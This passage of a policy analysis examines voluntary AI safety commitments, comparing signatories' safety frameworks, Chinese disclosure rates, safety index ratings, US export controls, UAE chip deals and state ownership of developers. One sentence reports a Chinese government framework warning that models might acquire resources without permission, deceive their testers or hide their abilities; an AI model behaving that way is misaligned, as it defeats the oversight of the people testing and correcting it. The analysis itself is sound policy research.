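Some of the promises, such as the one on model weights, were a poor fit for the later signatories because many of them don't train frontier models. But the scoring also helped such companies, because Wang and colleagues gave full marks for watermarking (marking AI-generated content so that people can recognise it) to those that make no audio or image models. If we leave out both promises and recalculate from the published scores, Forum members average 74% and the others 38%. The gap is slightly wider than before, so these two promises don't explain it.

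It is harder to correct for what companies chose not to publish. A company that kept a promise but published nothing about it got no point, even though only the promise on public reporting required publication. OpenAI and Google have large teams that write about safety, while Apple is known for secrecy and had signed only five months before the cut-off. Poor safety practice may explain some of Apple's 13% score, but the study can't show how much.

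Forum membership also raised companies' scores directly, because most companies that earned the point for sharing information about risks earned it by being members. This affects one of the 30 indicators, so it can explain only about three percentage points of the gap.

The study also has no scores from before the companies signed. The researchers suspect that the first group's business already fitted the promises better. In that case the gap would reflect which companies the White House approached first, and would not show whether adding more companies made anyone behave worse.

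It also provides little evidence about foreign signatories. The only two, Cohere and Stability AI, scored below the mean, but so did seven American companies.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

A better study would follow signatories and non-signatories over time, using data that both must report. Andrew King and Michael Lenox did this for the American chemical industry in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

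The industry's main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. All members had to take part. They promised to follow principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety, but the association did not penalise those that failed to do so.

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which factories must report the toxic chemicals they release, to track members and non-members of Responsible Care from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business. They found no sign that Responsible Care made its members improve faster. If anything, members improved more slowly than non-members.

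In a later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that taking part in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it.

Neither study isolates the effect of wide membership, because a small programme without penalties might have failed too. Lenox and Jennifer Nash came closer in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), which compared four trade association programmes and found that explicit penalties helped keep a programme from attracting a disproportionate number of poor performers. Heavy polluters have the most to gain from the reputation that membership brings, and without penalties they can get it without polluting less.

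AI companies may have the same incentive, since most of the six texts carry no penalty either. AI has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory, so outsiders have to rely mainly on what companies choose to publish.

### Which Seoul signatories published a framework

The Seoul commitments allow a more varied test because the signatories come from six countries and all promised to publish a safety framework. In December 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed that 12 of the 20 signatories had done so.

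The last two columns of the table follow METR's comparison from the same month, before Anthropic rewrote its policy. An asterisk marks the companies that joined in February 2025.

| Signatory | Headquarters | Owner | First published | Capability thresholds | Says when it would halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Private | September 2023 | Yes | Development and deployment |
| OpenAI | US | Private | December 2023 | Yes | Development and deployment |
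| Google | US | Founder-controlled | May 2024 | Yes | Development and deployment |
| Naver | South Korea | Listed | June 2024 | No | Deployment |
| Magic* | US | Private | July 2024 | Yes | Development |
| Meta | US | Founder-controlled | February 2025 | Yes | Development and deployment |
| Microsoft | US | Listed | February 2025 | Yes | Development and deployment |
| G42 | UAE | State-backed | February 2025 | Yes | Development and deployment |
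| Amazon | US | Listed | February 2025 | Yes | Deployment |
| xAI | US | Founder-controlled | February 2025 (draft) | Yes | Deployment |
| Cohere | Canada | Private | February 2025 | No | No |
| Nvidia* | US | Listed | March 2025 | No | Development |
| IBM | US | Listed | Only a summary of existing practices | – | – |
| Samsung | South Korea | Listed | Only a framework for AI that runs on devices | – | – |
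| Inflection | US | Private | None | – | – |
| Mistral | France | Private | None | – | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | State-owned | None | – | – |
| Zhipu, 01.AI*, MiniMax* | China | Private | None | – | – |

The promise seems to have had some effect. Six companies published their first framework in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, when the frameworks were due. No law required them to publish at the time. But the deadline did not prompt every signatory to publish, and after Nvidia no other signatory published a framework that year.

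The clearest divide is by country. Nine of the 11 American signatories have published a framework, compared with three of the nine others. None of the three Chinese signatories has published one. Eight of the American frameworks have capability thresholds, and G42's is the only non-American framework that has them.

Ownership explains less of the difference in who has published a framework. All three founder-controlled companies have published one, as have four of the six listed companies and four of the nine private ones. The private group's share is low mainly because it includes the three Chinese companies. The table has only one state-backed and one state-owned signatory, so it can't show much about government ownership.

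Joining late doesn't seem to matter much either. Ten of the 16 original signatories have published a framework, compared with two of the four that joined later. The two late joiners without a framework are both Chinese. Magic, another late joiner, published its framework seven months before it signed.

Distance from the frontier doesn't fully explain which companies failed to publish frameworks. G42, Naver and Cohere all published one, while Zhipu and Mistral, which are much closer to the frontier, did not. Both still lacked one in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

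Mistral may have an unpublished framework. It has signed the whole EU code, and developers that follow the code's safety chapter must give the Commission's AI Office a framework but don't always have to publish it. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports Mistral's argument that the index doesn't suit developers of open models. That is a fair complaint about some of the index's criteria, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a framework, since Meta was publishing open-weight models when it released its own.

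The frameworks also differ in what they cover. METR notes that Cohere and Nvidia emphasise the risks of particular uses, not only catastrophic ones. Cohere's framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. These are sensible concerns for a company that sells software to businesses, but they are hardly severe risks in the Seoul text's sense. The text allows other kinds of threshold, so a framework without capability thresholds does not necessarily break the promise. Still, at most 12 of the 20 signatories have kept it.

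The table will become less useful as a test of voluntary promises, because an American company that keeps its framework up to date may now be doing so only to comply with California's law.

### What Chinese developers disclose

Chinese companies might be keeping their promises in a different way. The China commitments include a promise of disclosure, and CAICT, the state think tank behind the commitments, said in July 2025 that it would help put this promise into practice.

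Few safety test results have become public. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis found safety results for 31 models (3.6%), and only nine of those had results available by the day of release. It found no safety disclosure for 813. All of the nine developers except Moonshot and StepFun had signed the China commitments.

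The 3.6% figure makes disclosure look rarer than it is, because SemiAnalysis counted each size and version of a model separately. A company that released a model in six sizes and published thorough tests of only the largest would score one out of six, although it had tested the model most likely to be dangerous. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis itself warned against using the figures to rank companies by safety. SemiAnalysis's review also covered only Chinese developers, so it can't show how American ones would do under the same rules.

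But SemiAnalysis's standard was easy to meet. It counted any published result that gave a number or a substantive conclusion about, for example, harmful outputs, privacy or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general statements that a company tests its models. Arab48 gives the example of DeepSeek, which says it evaluates safety and attacks its own models to find weaknesses. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it against any particular model.

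Chinese companies may also tell their government things they don't tell the public. Most chatbots open to the Chinese public have to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. However, that process mostly controls what a model says, so a company could pass it without testing whether its model helps people make weapons.

CAICT has run its own safety tests since April 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a programme that now covers coding models, AI agents and smartphones. It also cites an earlier review of three Chinese schemes, which rated CAICT's the best for regular updates. If CAICT published results for each signatory's main models, outsiders would learn more than from another round of signatures.

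The Chinese government has also begun to describe some of the risks that worry Western researchers. Its AI safety governance framework of September 2026 warns that models might acquire resources without permission, deceive the people testing them or hide their abilities, according to Arab48. If Chinese developers treat safety mainly as a matter of following rules, as Graylin and colleagues found, official guidance like this may lead to more testing than the Seoul commitments have.

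### Ratings of Chinese and Western developers

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, rates developers on a common scale. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. A score of 4.0 is an A and 1.0 is a D. The earlier scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December.

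| Company | Signed at Seoul | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | No | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | – | 0.33 |

The seven Seoul signatories average 1.45 in July 2026, and the two companies that did not sign, Alibaba and DeepSeek, average 0.67. The four highest-scoring American companies account for the whole difference, because the other three signatories average 0.62.

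Zhipu and Alibaba make the most useful comparison because both work under Chinese law and publish open-weight models. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments and Alibaba did not, yet their scores on the index are almost identical, and both got a D– for safety frameworks. If signing had changed Zhipu's behaviour much, the gap would probably be bigger, especially since the index counts signing as one of its indicators, which should have given Zhipu a small advantage.

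Zhipu is more open than one would expect from the scores. It was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's questions in 2026, and its chief executive was the only leader from the nine companies to sign an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely. In December 2025 the institute reported that Zhipu was working on a plan for existential risk, but by summer 2026 the institute was criticising the company for leaving the matter entirely to government guidance.

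These ratings have the same weakness as the other evidence, since a company that publishes little will score badly however careful it is. The reviewers had no fixed weights for the indicators and could not verify what companies told them, so small differences in score mean little. The institute also organised the superintelligence statement that it uses as an indicator, so the index partly measures agreement with the institute's views.

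xAI's score is harder to dismiss. The company is American, had published a framework with thresholds and had signed at Seoul as one of the original 16, but it fell from fourth place to seventh in seven months. The reviewers found that nothing in its procedures connected crossing a threshold with a decision about whether to release the model. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause. All four had been among the first companies to make voluntary commitments, and all four belonged to the small group that scored best in the White House study. The Chinese signatories never published such promises in the first place, but the most important retreats since 2025 have come from the companies that any shorter list would have kept.

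## Whether export controls keep developers out of shared commitments

Only three Chinese developers have signed a text that American companies also signed. US export controls might help explain this, because a company has little reason to trust a safety effort led by countries that are trying to deny it chips. But the controls might also help the commitments, if they slow Chinese developers enough for American ones to feel they have time to be careful.

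### How the controls work

One set of US export rules depends on where the buyer is based. Since October 2022 exporters have needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and a year later the Commerce Department extended the requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they take delivery. Exporters therefore need a licence to supply DeepSeek, which is not on the Entity List, with Nvidia's best chips.

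The Entity List names particular organisations. According to the Federal Register (2025), officials adding one need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it acts, or might act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

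Exporters then usually need a licence to send that organisation anything covered by US export rules, including ordinary software and unpublished technical information. The rules don't cover information that is already public, and they don't stop an American company from buying from a listed company or signing the same document. Zhipu is on the Entity List and still offers its models through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

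People often confuse the Entity List with the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Pentagon's list mainly restricts business with the Pentagon and doesn't block chip purchases. *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* (Frontado, 2026) reported that Alibaba was added in June. Alibaba sued, and in October a judge blocked some of the restrictions, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*.

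### The rules in December 2026

For most of the past year, the Trump administration loosened its export controls in practice. The Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional records described in RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). Some of those chips may not have arrived, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping its H200 chip to China. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

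That changed in November, after reports that the Commerce Department had ignored chip smuggling. On 16 November it issued a rule on remote access, because Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad, which could legally buy chips that the companies themselves could not. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s.

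The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, except for American companies that meet reporting requirements. It took effect on 19 November.

Four days later the department made its first additions to the Entity List since October 2025, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. The seven companies added were Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China; five companies linked to it; and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba told Bloomberg that Apex had never diverted restricted chips (The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*).

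Former National Security Council official Chris McGuire thinks these listings will do little, because they lack the label that would extend them to more goods made abroad. Most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and that Megaspeed's licence applications will now face a presumption of denial.

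### Which signatories are on the Entity List

Seven of the 17 companies that signed the China commitments were on the list in late November 2026, compared with one of the 20 Seoul signatories. That one was Zhipu, which signed both texts, so seven of the 34 signatories overall were on the list.

| Signatory | Listed since | Main reason given | Texts signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | May 2019 | Alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran | China |
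| iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime | October 2019 | Alleged role in repression in Xinjiang | China |
| 360 Security (as Qihoo 360) | June 2020 | Risk of buying for the Chinese military | China |
| Fourth Paradigm | March 2023 | Support for military modernisation | China |
| Zhipu | January 2025 | Support for military modernisation | Seoul, China |

This count is of corporate groups, and the company on the list isn't always the one that signed. SenseTime told investors that only a Beijing subsidiary was on the list, while a Shanghai company signed the commitments. I left Alibaba out because the list names only Apex. Including it would raise the Chinese count to eight.

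Six of these companies were on the list before the Seoul summit. None of them signed there, but all six signed the Chinese text seven months later. This is only weak evidence that listing keeps companies out of international commitments, because only two of the six, iFlytek and SenseTime, are mainly model developers. Thirteen developers signed the Chinese text, and 11 of them were unlisted in May 2024. If three of the 13 had been chosen at random to sign in Seoul, all three would have been unlisted about 58% of the time.

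The Entity List also can't explain the most important absences. The five leading developers that did not sign at Seoul are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Xiaomi, and none of them was on the Entity List in 2024. Zhipu is the only one of the twelve leading developers on the Entity List today, and it is also the only Chinese one that signed at Seoul.

The broader chip controls apply to every Chinese developer, including Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, which all signed. The controls could have discouraged all of the absentees from signing, but something else must explain why those three signed and the others did not.

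### Zhipu's listing

Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024 and the Chinese commitments that December. On 16 January 2025, four days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department put Zhipu and nine related companies on the Entity List. The department said in the Federal Register that the companies advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The notice included no further evidence and did not mention safety commitments. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.

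The day after the US added Zhipu to its entity list, MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that the listing would probably hurt business confidence and international cooperation. But on 7 February, 22 days after the listing, the British government added two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, to the Seoul list, which already included Zhipu. The US listing evidently did not stop them from appearing beside Zhipu.

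Export controls may still have deterred some companies from signing. The February date is when the British government updated its page, so the two companies could have agreed to sign before 16 January. They were also fairly small, and 01.AI had just given up training the largest models, so they may have had less to lose than Alibaba or Tencent. Nobody has said how many companies were considering signing. No company from China or anywhere else has joined since.

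The sequence is better evidence that signing offers no protection. A Chinese executive could reasonably conclude that the US government gives companies no credit for promising to withhold dangerous models. But nothing suggests that signing hurt Zhipu either.

Zhipu remained on the list of Seoul signatories after the US government added the company to the Entity List. Being on the Entity List does little to explain why Zhipu hasn't published a safety framework, because MiniMax and 01.AI aren't on it and haven't published one either.

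### Do the controls reduce trust?

The controls have led to retaliation. Two weeks after the Pentagon named Alibaba and others on a list in June, China banned exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to ten American organisations, including two rare-earth companies. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the ban as a response to the Pentagon's list.

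The state-run Global Times quotes an analyst who complains that Washington acts on "presumed risks rather than proven violations". This is a fair description of the law, since the Entity List's test allows officials to act on a significant risk, so a company can't easily clear itself by showing that it has done nothing wrong.

However, the two governments have kept talking. President Trump's November meeting with Xi Jinping went ahead even though the remote-access rule came out just as he set off, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The idea that distrust has kept any particular developer from signing is conjecture. Singer, writing 12 days after Zhipu's listing, did not mention it as an obstacle to recruiting more Chinese companies.

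### Do they block the exchange of safety information?

Export controls can stop developers from sharing some safety work. Suppose an American developer finds a way to remove dangerous biological knowledge from an open-weight model and wants to send Zhipu the unpublished code. The developer would probably need a licence, which the government would presumably refuse. It could publish the code instead, but some safety information, such as a working method for defeating a model's safeguards, is too dangerous to publish.

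Organizations can also be more cautious than the law requires. After the US government listed Huawei in May 2019, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that publishes many technical journals, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers. It lifted the ban within two weeks, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. American companies were also unsure whether they could discuss technical standards with Huawei, so the department wrote an exception for standards work in 2020 and extended it to other listed companies in 2022.

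That exception probably would not cover a private warning between two AI developers, but it is a good model for one that would. The harm is conjecture for now, since there is no public case of the Entity List leading a Seoul signatory to withhold safety information from Zhipu. American developers also have commercial reasons to keep such information to themselves.

### Do they encourage domestic chips and open weights?

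There is good evidence that the controls encourage Chinese companies to use domestic chips. Alibaba expects its own increasingly sophisticated chips to offset the longer-term effects of the November rule, according to The Business Times. In January 2026, a year after the US added it to the Entity List, Zhipu released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei chips. The controls are not the only cause, because Chinese officials have wanted self-sufficiency for decades. As China's need for American chips falls, the US government can ask for less in return for them.

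The link to open-weight release is more speculative. A developer short of chips may struggle to serve millions of users itself, and publishing the weights lets other people run the model on their own chips. But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) gives the simpler explanation that publishing weights won trust and customers around the world for companies that were catching up. Meta and Mistral published weights too, though they faced no such controls. Comparing Chinese developers before and after the controls wouldn't help much, since nearly all of their important language models came out after October 2022.

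### Do they slow Chinese developers enough to matter?

Supporters of export controls mostly argue that they limit China's military power. In November the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party alleged that Beijing was using smuggling and "industrial-scale fraud" as well as legal purchases to build up its AI industry and strengthen its military (*US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026)). Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, said of chip sales that "we are arming China". If supporters are right, controls could be justified even if they left the Seoul commitments without any Chinese signatories.

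Dario Amodei argues that a lead over China would let American developers slow down, which bears more directly on safety commitments. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If China's capacity doubled every year, a rate assumed here only for illustration, losing a quarter of it would set the country back about five months, and losing a third about seven. Either delay would be substantial compared with China's existing lag of well under a year.

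The rule won't remove all of that capacity, because companies can get licences or stay under the limit at each data centre. Smuggling also weakens the controls. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified publicly to the Senate in early December, amid questions about how banned chips had reached China. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* (2026) sets out several of the cases:

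- The US Justice Department has brought about six smuggling cases. In one, it accuses employees of Super Micro, a server maker, of illegally sending $510 million worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. The accused allegedly used dummy servers to fool inspectors and a hairdryer to remove labels.
- Huang had previously insisted that the largest servers were too big to smuggle. In August Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 servers, worth roughly $40 million.
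- Public records show that Chinese universities and research institutes were still buying restricted Nvidia chips in November.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, also claimed in a post on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant built their latest models with banned Nvidia chips. Nobody appears to have confirmed this.

Supporters can reply that this shows weak enforcement, and that controls with so many gaps have never been properly tested. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) announced that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had made a similar complaint in July when she used a statutory power to demand information from the administration. Stronger enforcement might well slow Chinese developers more.

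It is less clear that American developers would use the extra time to be careful. Anthropic's six-week training delay fits the argument, but the company announced it within two weeks of the new rule taking effect, too soon for the rule to have slowed anyone. Export controls also do not reduce competition among the leading American developers, which are one another's closest rivals.

### Chips in return for conditions in the UAE

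Washington has treated the UAE very differently from China. It worried that chips or technology sent to the UAE might reach Beijing, but it used its control over chips to bargain with the Emiratis.

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, a state-backed technology company in Abu Dhabi. The two companies said they had given the US and UAE governments assurances through a binding agreement, the first of its kind. The New York Times reported that G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations and accept protections on the technology it received. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters that a breach could lead to financial penalties, enforceable through arbitration in London.

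The Emirati government made its own promises in May 2025, as part of an agreement for a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The White House said the UAE had agreed to align its national security rules more closely with American ones, prevent the diversion of US technology, and invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. That November the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips if it met strict security and reporting requirements.

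The full agreements are not public, but their main terms look quite different from the promises G42 made at Seoul five weeks after the Microsoft deal.

| | Seoul commitments | Conditions for US chips |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Severe harm from G42's own models | Diversion of chips and technology, above all to China |
| What G42 must do | Publish a safety framework, set risk thresholds and hold back a model that is too dangerous | Remove Chinese equipment, secure the technology and report to the US government |
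| Who checks | No named body | Microsoft and the Commerce Department |
| Cost of a breach | Damage to its reputation | Financial penalties, or the loss of future chips |

The chip conditions were much more demanding for G42, which had to give up suppliers and let outsiders monitor its use of the technology. Accepting them is better evidence of a constraint than signing the Seoul commitments. But none of the published conditions requires G42 to test its models for dangerous abilities or stop at a threshold. The two sets of promises overlap mainly on security against theft.

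China's Zhipu and the UAE's G42 signed the same text on the same day. The UK government singled out their promise not to deploy models whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce. The US government then treated the two companies differently because of their relationships with China. Eight months after they signed, it put Zhipu on the Entity List, and within 18 months of the signing it had given G42 permission to buy some of the world's best chips.

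A government could add safety conditions to a chip licence, such as outside testing or a published framework. The US has already used export controls to get safeguards from an American developer. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and it lifted the controls on Fable after the company added safeguards, according to Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*. The same method would be harder with Chinese developers, because they have more alternatives to American chips than G42 does and Congress might object to any sale, whatever its safety conditions.

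### China's restrictions on exporting its own models

China is considering similar controls. In July its officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The Business Times' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the commerce ministry had also asked about restricting foreign downloads of model weights.

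On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's export control catalogue. It would ban exports of six and require licences for the other 17. The core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model met any of several tests:

- its training used at least 10^26 computing operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max do
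- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures that include performance, usage and safety
- its developer trained it on "important data", which roughly means data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety.

The Biden administration used the same figure of 10^26 operations in its January 2025 rule restricting exports of closed American models' weights. The US government never enforced that rule, and the November chip rule formally rescinded it. The Chinese test on safety rankings is odder, because it could make a model harder to export for being unusually safe.

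The commerce ministry says the controls would prevent misuse and help keep AI under human control. They would let Beijing stop a company like Moonshot from sending a dangerous model abroad, which no voluntary commitment does. But the draft exempts already public open-source technology and promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports. If those licences are automatic in practice, the controls will do little to stop the release of dangerous open-weight models. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that the final rules will determine how licensing works for overseas transfers.

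The proposals were still a draft on 17 November, when the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal analysed them, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. But a temporary registration requirement has applied since 16 October. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a covered technology abroad or license it for use there, and the law firm says this includes licensing model weights.

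The draft could also make it harder for outsiders to test Chinese models. Giving an unreleased model's weights to a British or American safety institute might count as a technology export, although the ministry has promised automatic licences for some joint research. According to Shivam, the restrictions would not cover access through websites, apps and APIs (connections that let other software use a model). Foreign testers could therefore still prompt a Chinese model over the internet, but without the weights they would learn less about how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

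## Whether state ownership makes a commitment more or less credible

A government that owns a developer can decide directly whether the developer keeps its commitments, whereas export rules apply to every developer in the country. Governments own or back six of the 57 signatories. They also hold smaller stakes in several others or buy a lot from them.

### Who stands behind the state-linked signatories

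State control is clearest at the Technology Innovation Institute. It belongs to the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council, according to the institute's *Falcon Team*. STS forum describes the council as setting the emirate's technology priorities, and the Abu Dhabi Media Office reports that the crown prince chairs the council's board. The government is also a customer, since its Department of Government Enablement adopted the institute's Falcon language models for TAMM, the emirate's platform for public services. No outside shareholder could object if Abu Dhabi's leaders wanted to hold back a Falcon model.

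G42 is linked to the state mostly through people. The company started in 2018 under Sheikh Tahnoon's Royal Group, and its main funding has always come from the UAE, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. The state fund Mubadala got its minority stake in exchange for two technology businesses, according to Khan's *UAE's Mubadala takes stake in Abu Dhabi AI firm Group 42*. The Abu Dhabi Media Office named seven directors in November 2025. Three of them have held senior state posts: Sheikh Tahnoon, who is Abu Dhabi's deputy ruler and the UAE's national security adviser; the head of Mubadala; and the chairman of the emirate's finance department. The last two titles come from Silver Lake, an American investor in G42. These three are not a majority, but the other four directors would presumably be reluctant to outvote Sheikh Tahnoon.

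China's central government owns the parent groups of China Mobile and China Telecom. Party rules require the Communist Party committee in each group to discuss major decisions before the board takes them. The China AI Industry Alliance lists China Mobile's parent group as a signatory of the China commitments, so the promise seems to cover the whole group, but China Telecom signed only through its AI subsidiary.

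China Mobile is also the largest shareholder in another signatory, iFlytek, with 10.1%. iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, holds 5.57% in his own name, according to Simply Wall St's *iFLYTEK CO.,LTD*. But FilingReader's *Iflytek raises 4bn yuan for AI education project* (2025) calls Liu the controlling shareholder, with about 11%. The higher figure presumably includes shares whose votes he controls through other companies or agreements. China Mobile can vote against iFlytek's management but can't tell it what to do.

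Zhipu raised over 3 billion yuan (about $410 million) of state capital from Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai between March and July 2025, according to Zhang (2025). Caixin Global (2025) reported that 1 billion of that came from Shanghai's state-backed investors. Funds linked to Beijing's local government were already shareholders, according to DIGITIMES. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that more Beijing state capital came in when Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Estimates of what Zhipu raised before listing range from 8.4 billion to 16 billion yuan, so the 3 billion was about 19% to 36% of the total.

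Zhipu could probably have managed for a while without the state's 3 billion yuan. It was spending about 327 million yuan a month in the first half of 2025, so the state's money covered roughly nine months. In October it had 8.9 billion yuan in cash, short-term investments and bank facilities. Without the state's money, the remaining 5.9 billion would have lasted about 18 months at the same rate, giving Zhipu time to look for other investors. It therefore seems right to class Zhipu as a private company with state shareholders, although the state's investment may have encouraged others to invest.

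BharatGen would fail the same test. India's science ministry funded it at the start, and in 2025 the national AI programme promised it a further 9.9 billion rupees (about $110 million). It has no commercial backing on a similar scale.

The table orders these signatories from direct control to looser influence, with four American developers added for comparison.

| Signatory | The government's main hold on it | What the government could do |
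|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute | Runs it through a government council | Order it to stop a release |
| China Mobile, China Telecom AI | Owns the parent groups | Replace the executives |
| BharatGen | Pays for most of its work | End its funding |
| G42 | A member of the ruling family chairs it, and a state fund owns part of it | Press it through the chairman and other directors |
| iFlytek | A state-owned company is its largest single shareholder | Vote against the management |
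| Zhipu | Local government funds own minority stakes | Refuse it more capital |
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Buys from them and controls their exports | Cancel contracts or restrict sales |

### State influence in China and the West

State ownership doesn't separate Chinese developers from Western ones. Two of the 17 companies that signed the China commitments are state-owned. The other three state-owned signatories belong to Abu Dhabi, India and Switzerland (through Swisscom).

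Shareholdings understate the Chinese government's influence. Chinese law requires private companies to accommodate Communist Party branches, though these usually have less formal power than the committees in state-owned companies. In 2021 a state investor took a 1% stake in an important ByteDance subsidiary and a seat on its board. Singer thinks Chinese companies have more explicit ties to government than Western ones do, and notes that China's premier invited DeepSeek's chief executive to comment on the draft of the government's annual work report.

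But Western developers also have ties to governments. France's public investment bank owns part of Mistral, and in January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement to use the company's models. Neither fact makes Mistral state-backed, because it has many private investors and customers. Observers abroad might be more suspicious of a Chinese company with the same two ties.

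### Gulf money in American developers

Gulf governments have invested in three of the leading American developers. The most active is MGX, an Abu Dhabi company that Mubadala and G42 set up in 2024. It invested in OpenAI that October, in xAI in December and in Anthropic in February 2026. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42, so he chairs one Seoul signatory and an investor in three others.

Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in xAI and joined Anthropic's September 2025 funding round. Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX bought xAI.

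These stakes are too small to give control. Humain's $3 billion was about 1.3% of xAI's reported value of $230 billion. The investors in Anthropic's February 2026 round together got about 8% of the company ($30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion), and MGX was only one of them.

An investor with 1% can still have influence if the company hopes it will invest again. In a memo to Anthropic's staff that Wired published in July 2025, Dario Amodei worried that the prospect of future investment would give Gulf states some soft power. There is no public evidence that a Gulf fund has asked any of the three companies to change a safety policy. Gulf money is more likely to help all three build bigger models sooner.

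### Washington's leverage over its own developers

The US government has more influence over American developers than Gulf investors do, even though it does not own them. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That July President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A developer that wanted federal customers had to consider both principles when deciding how its model should behave.

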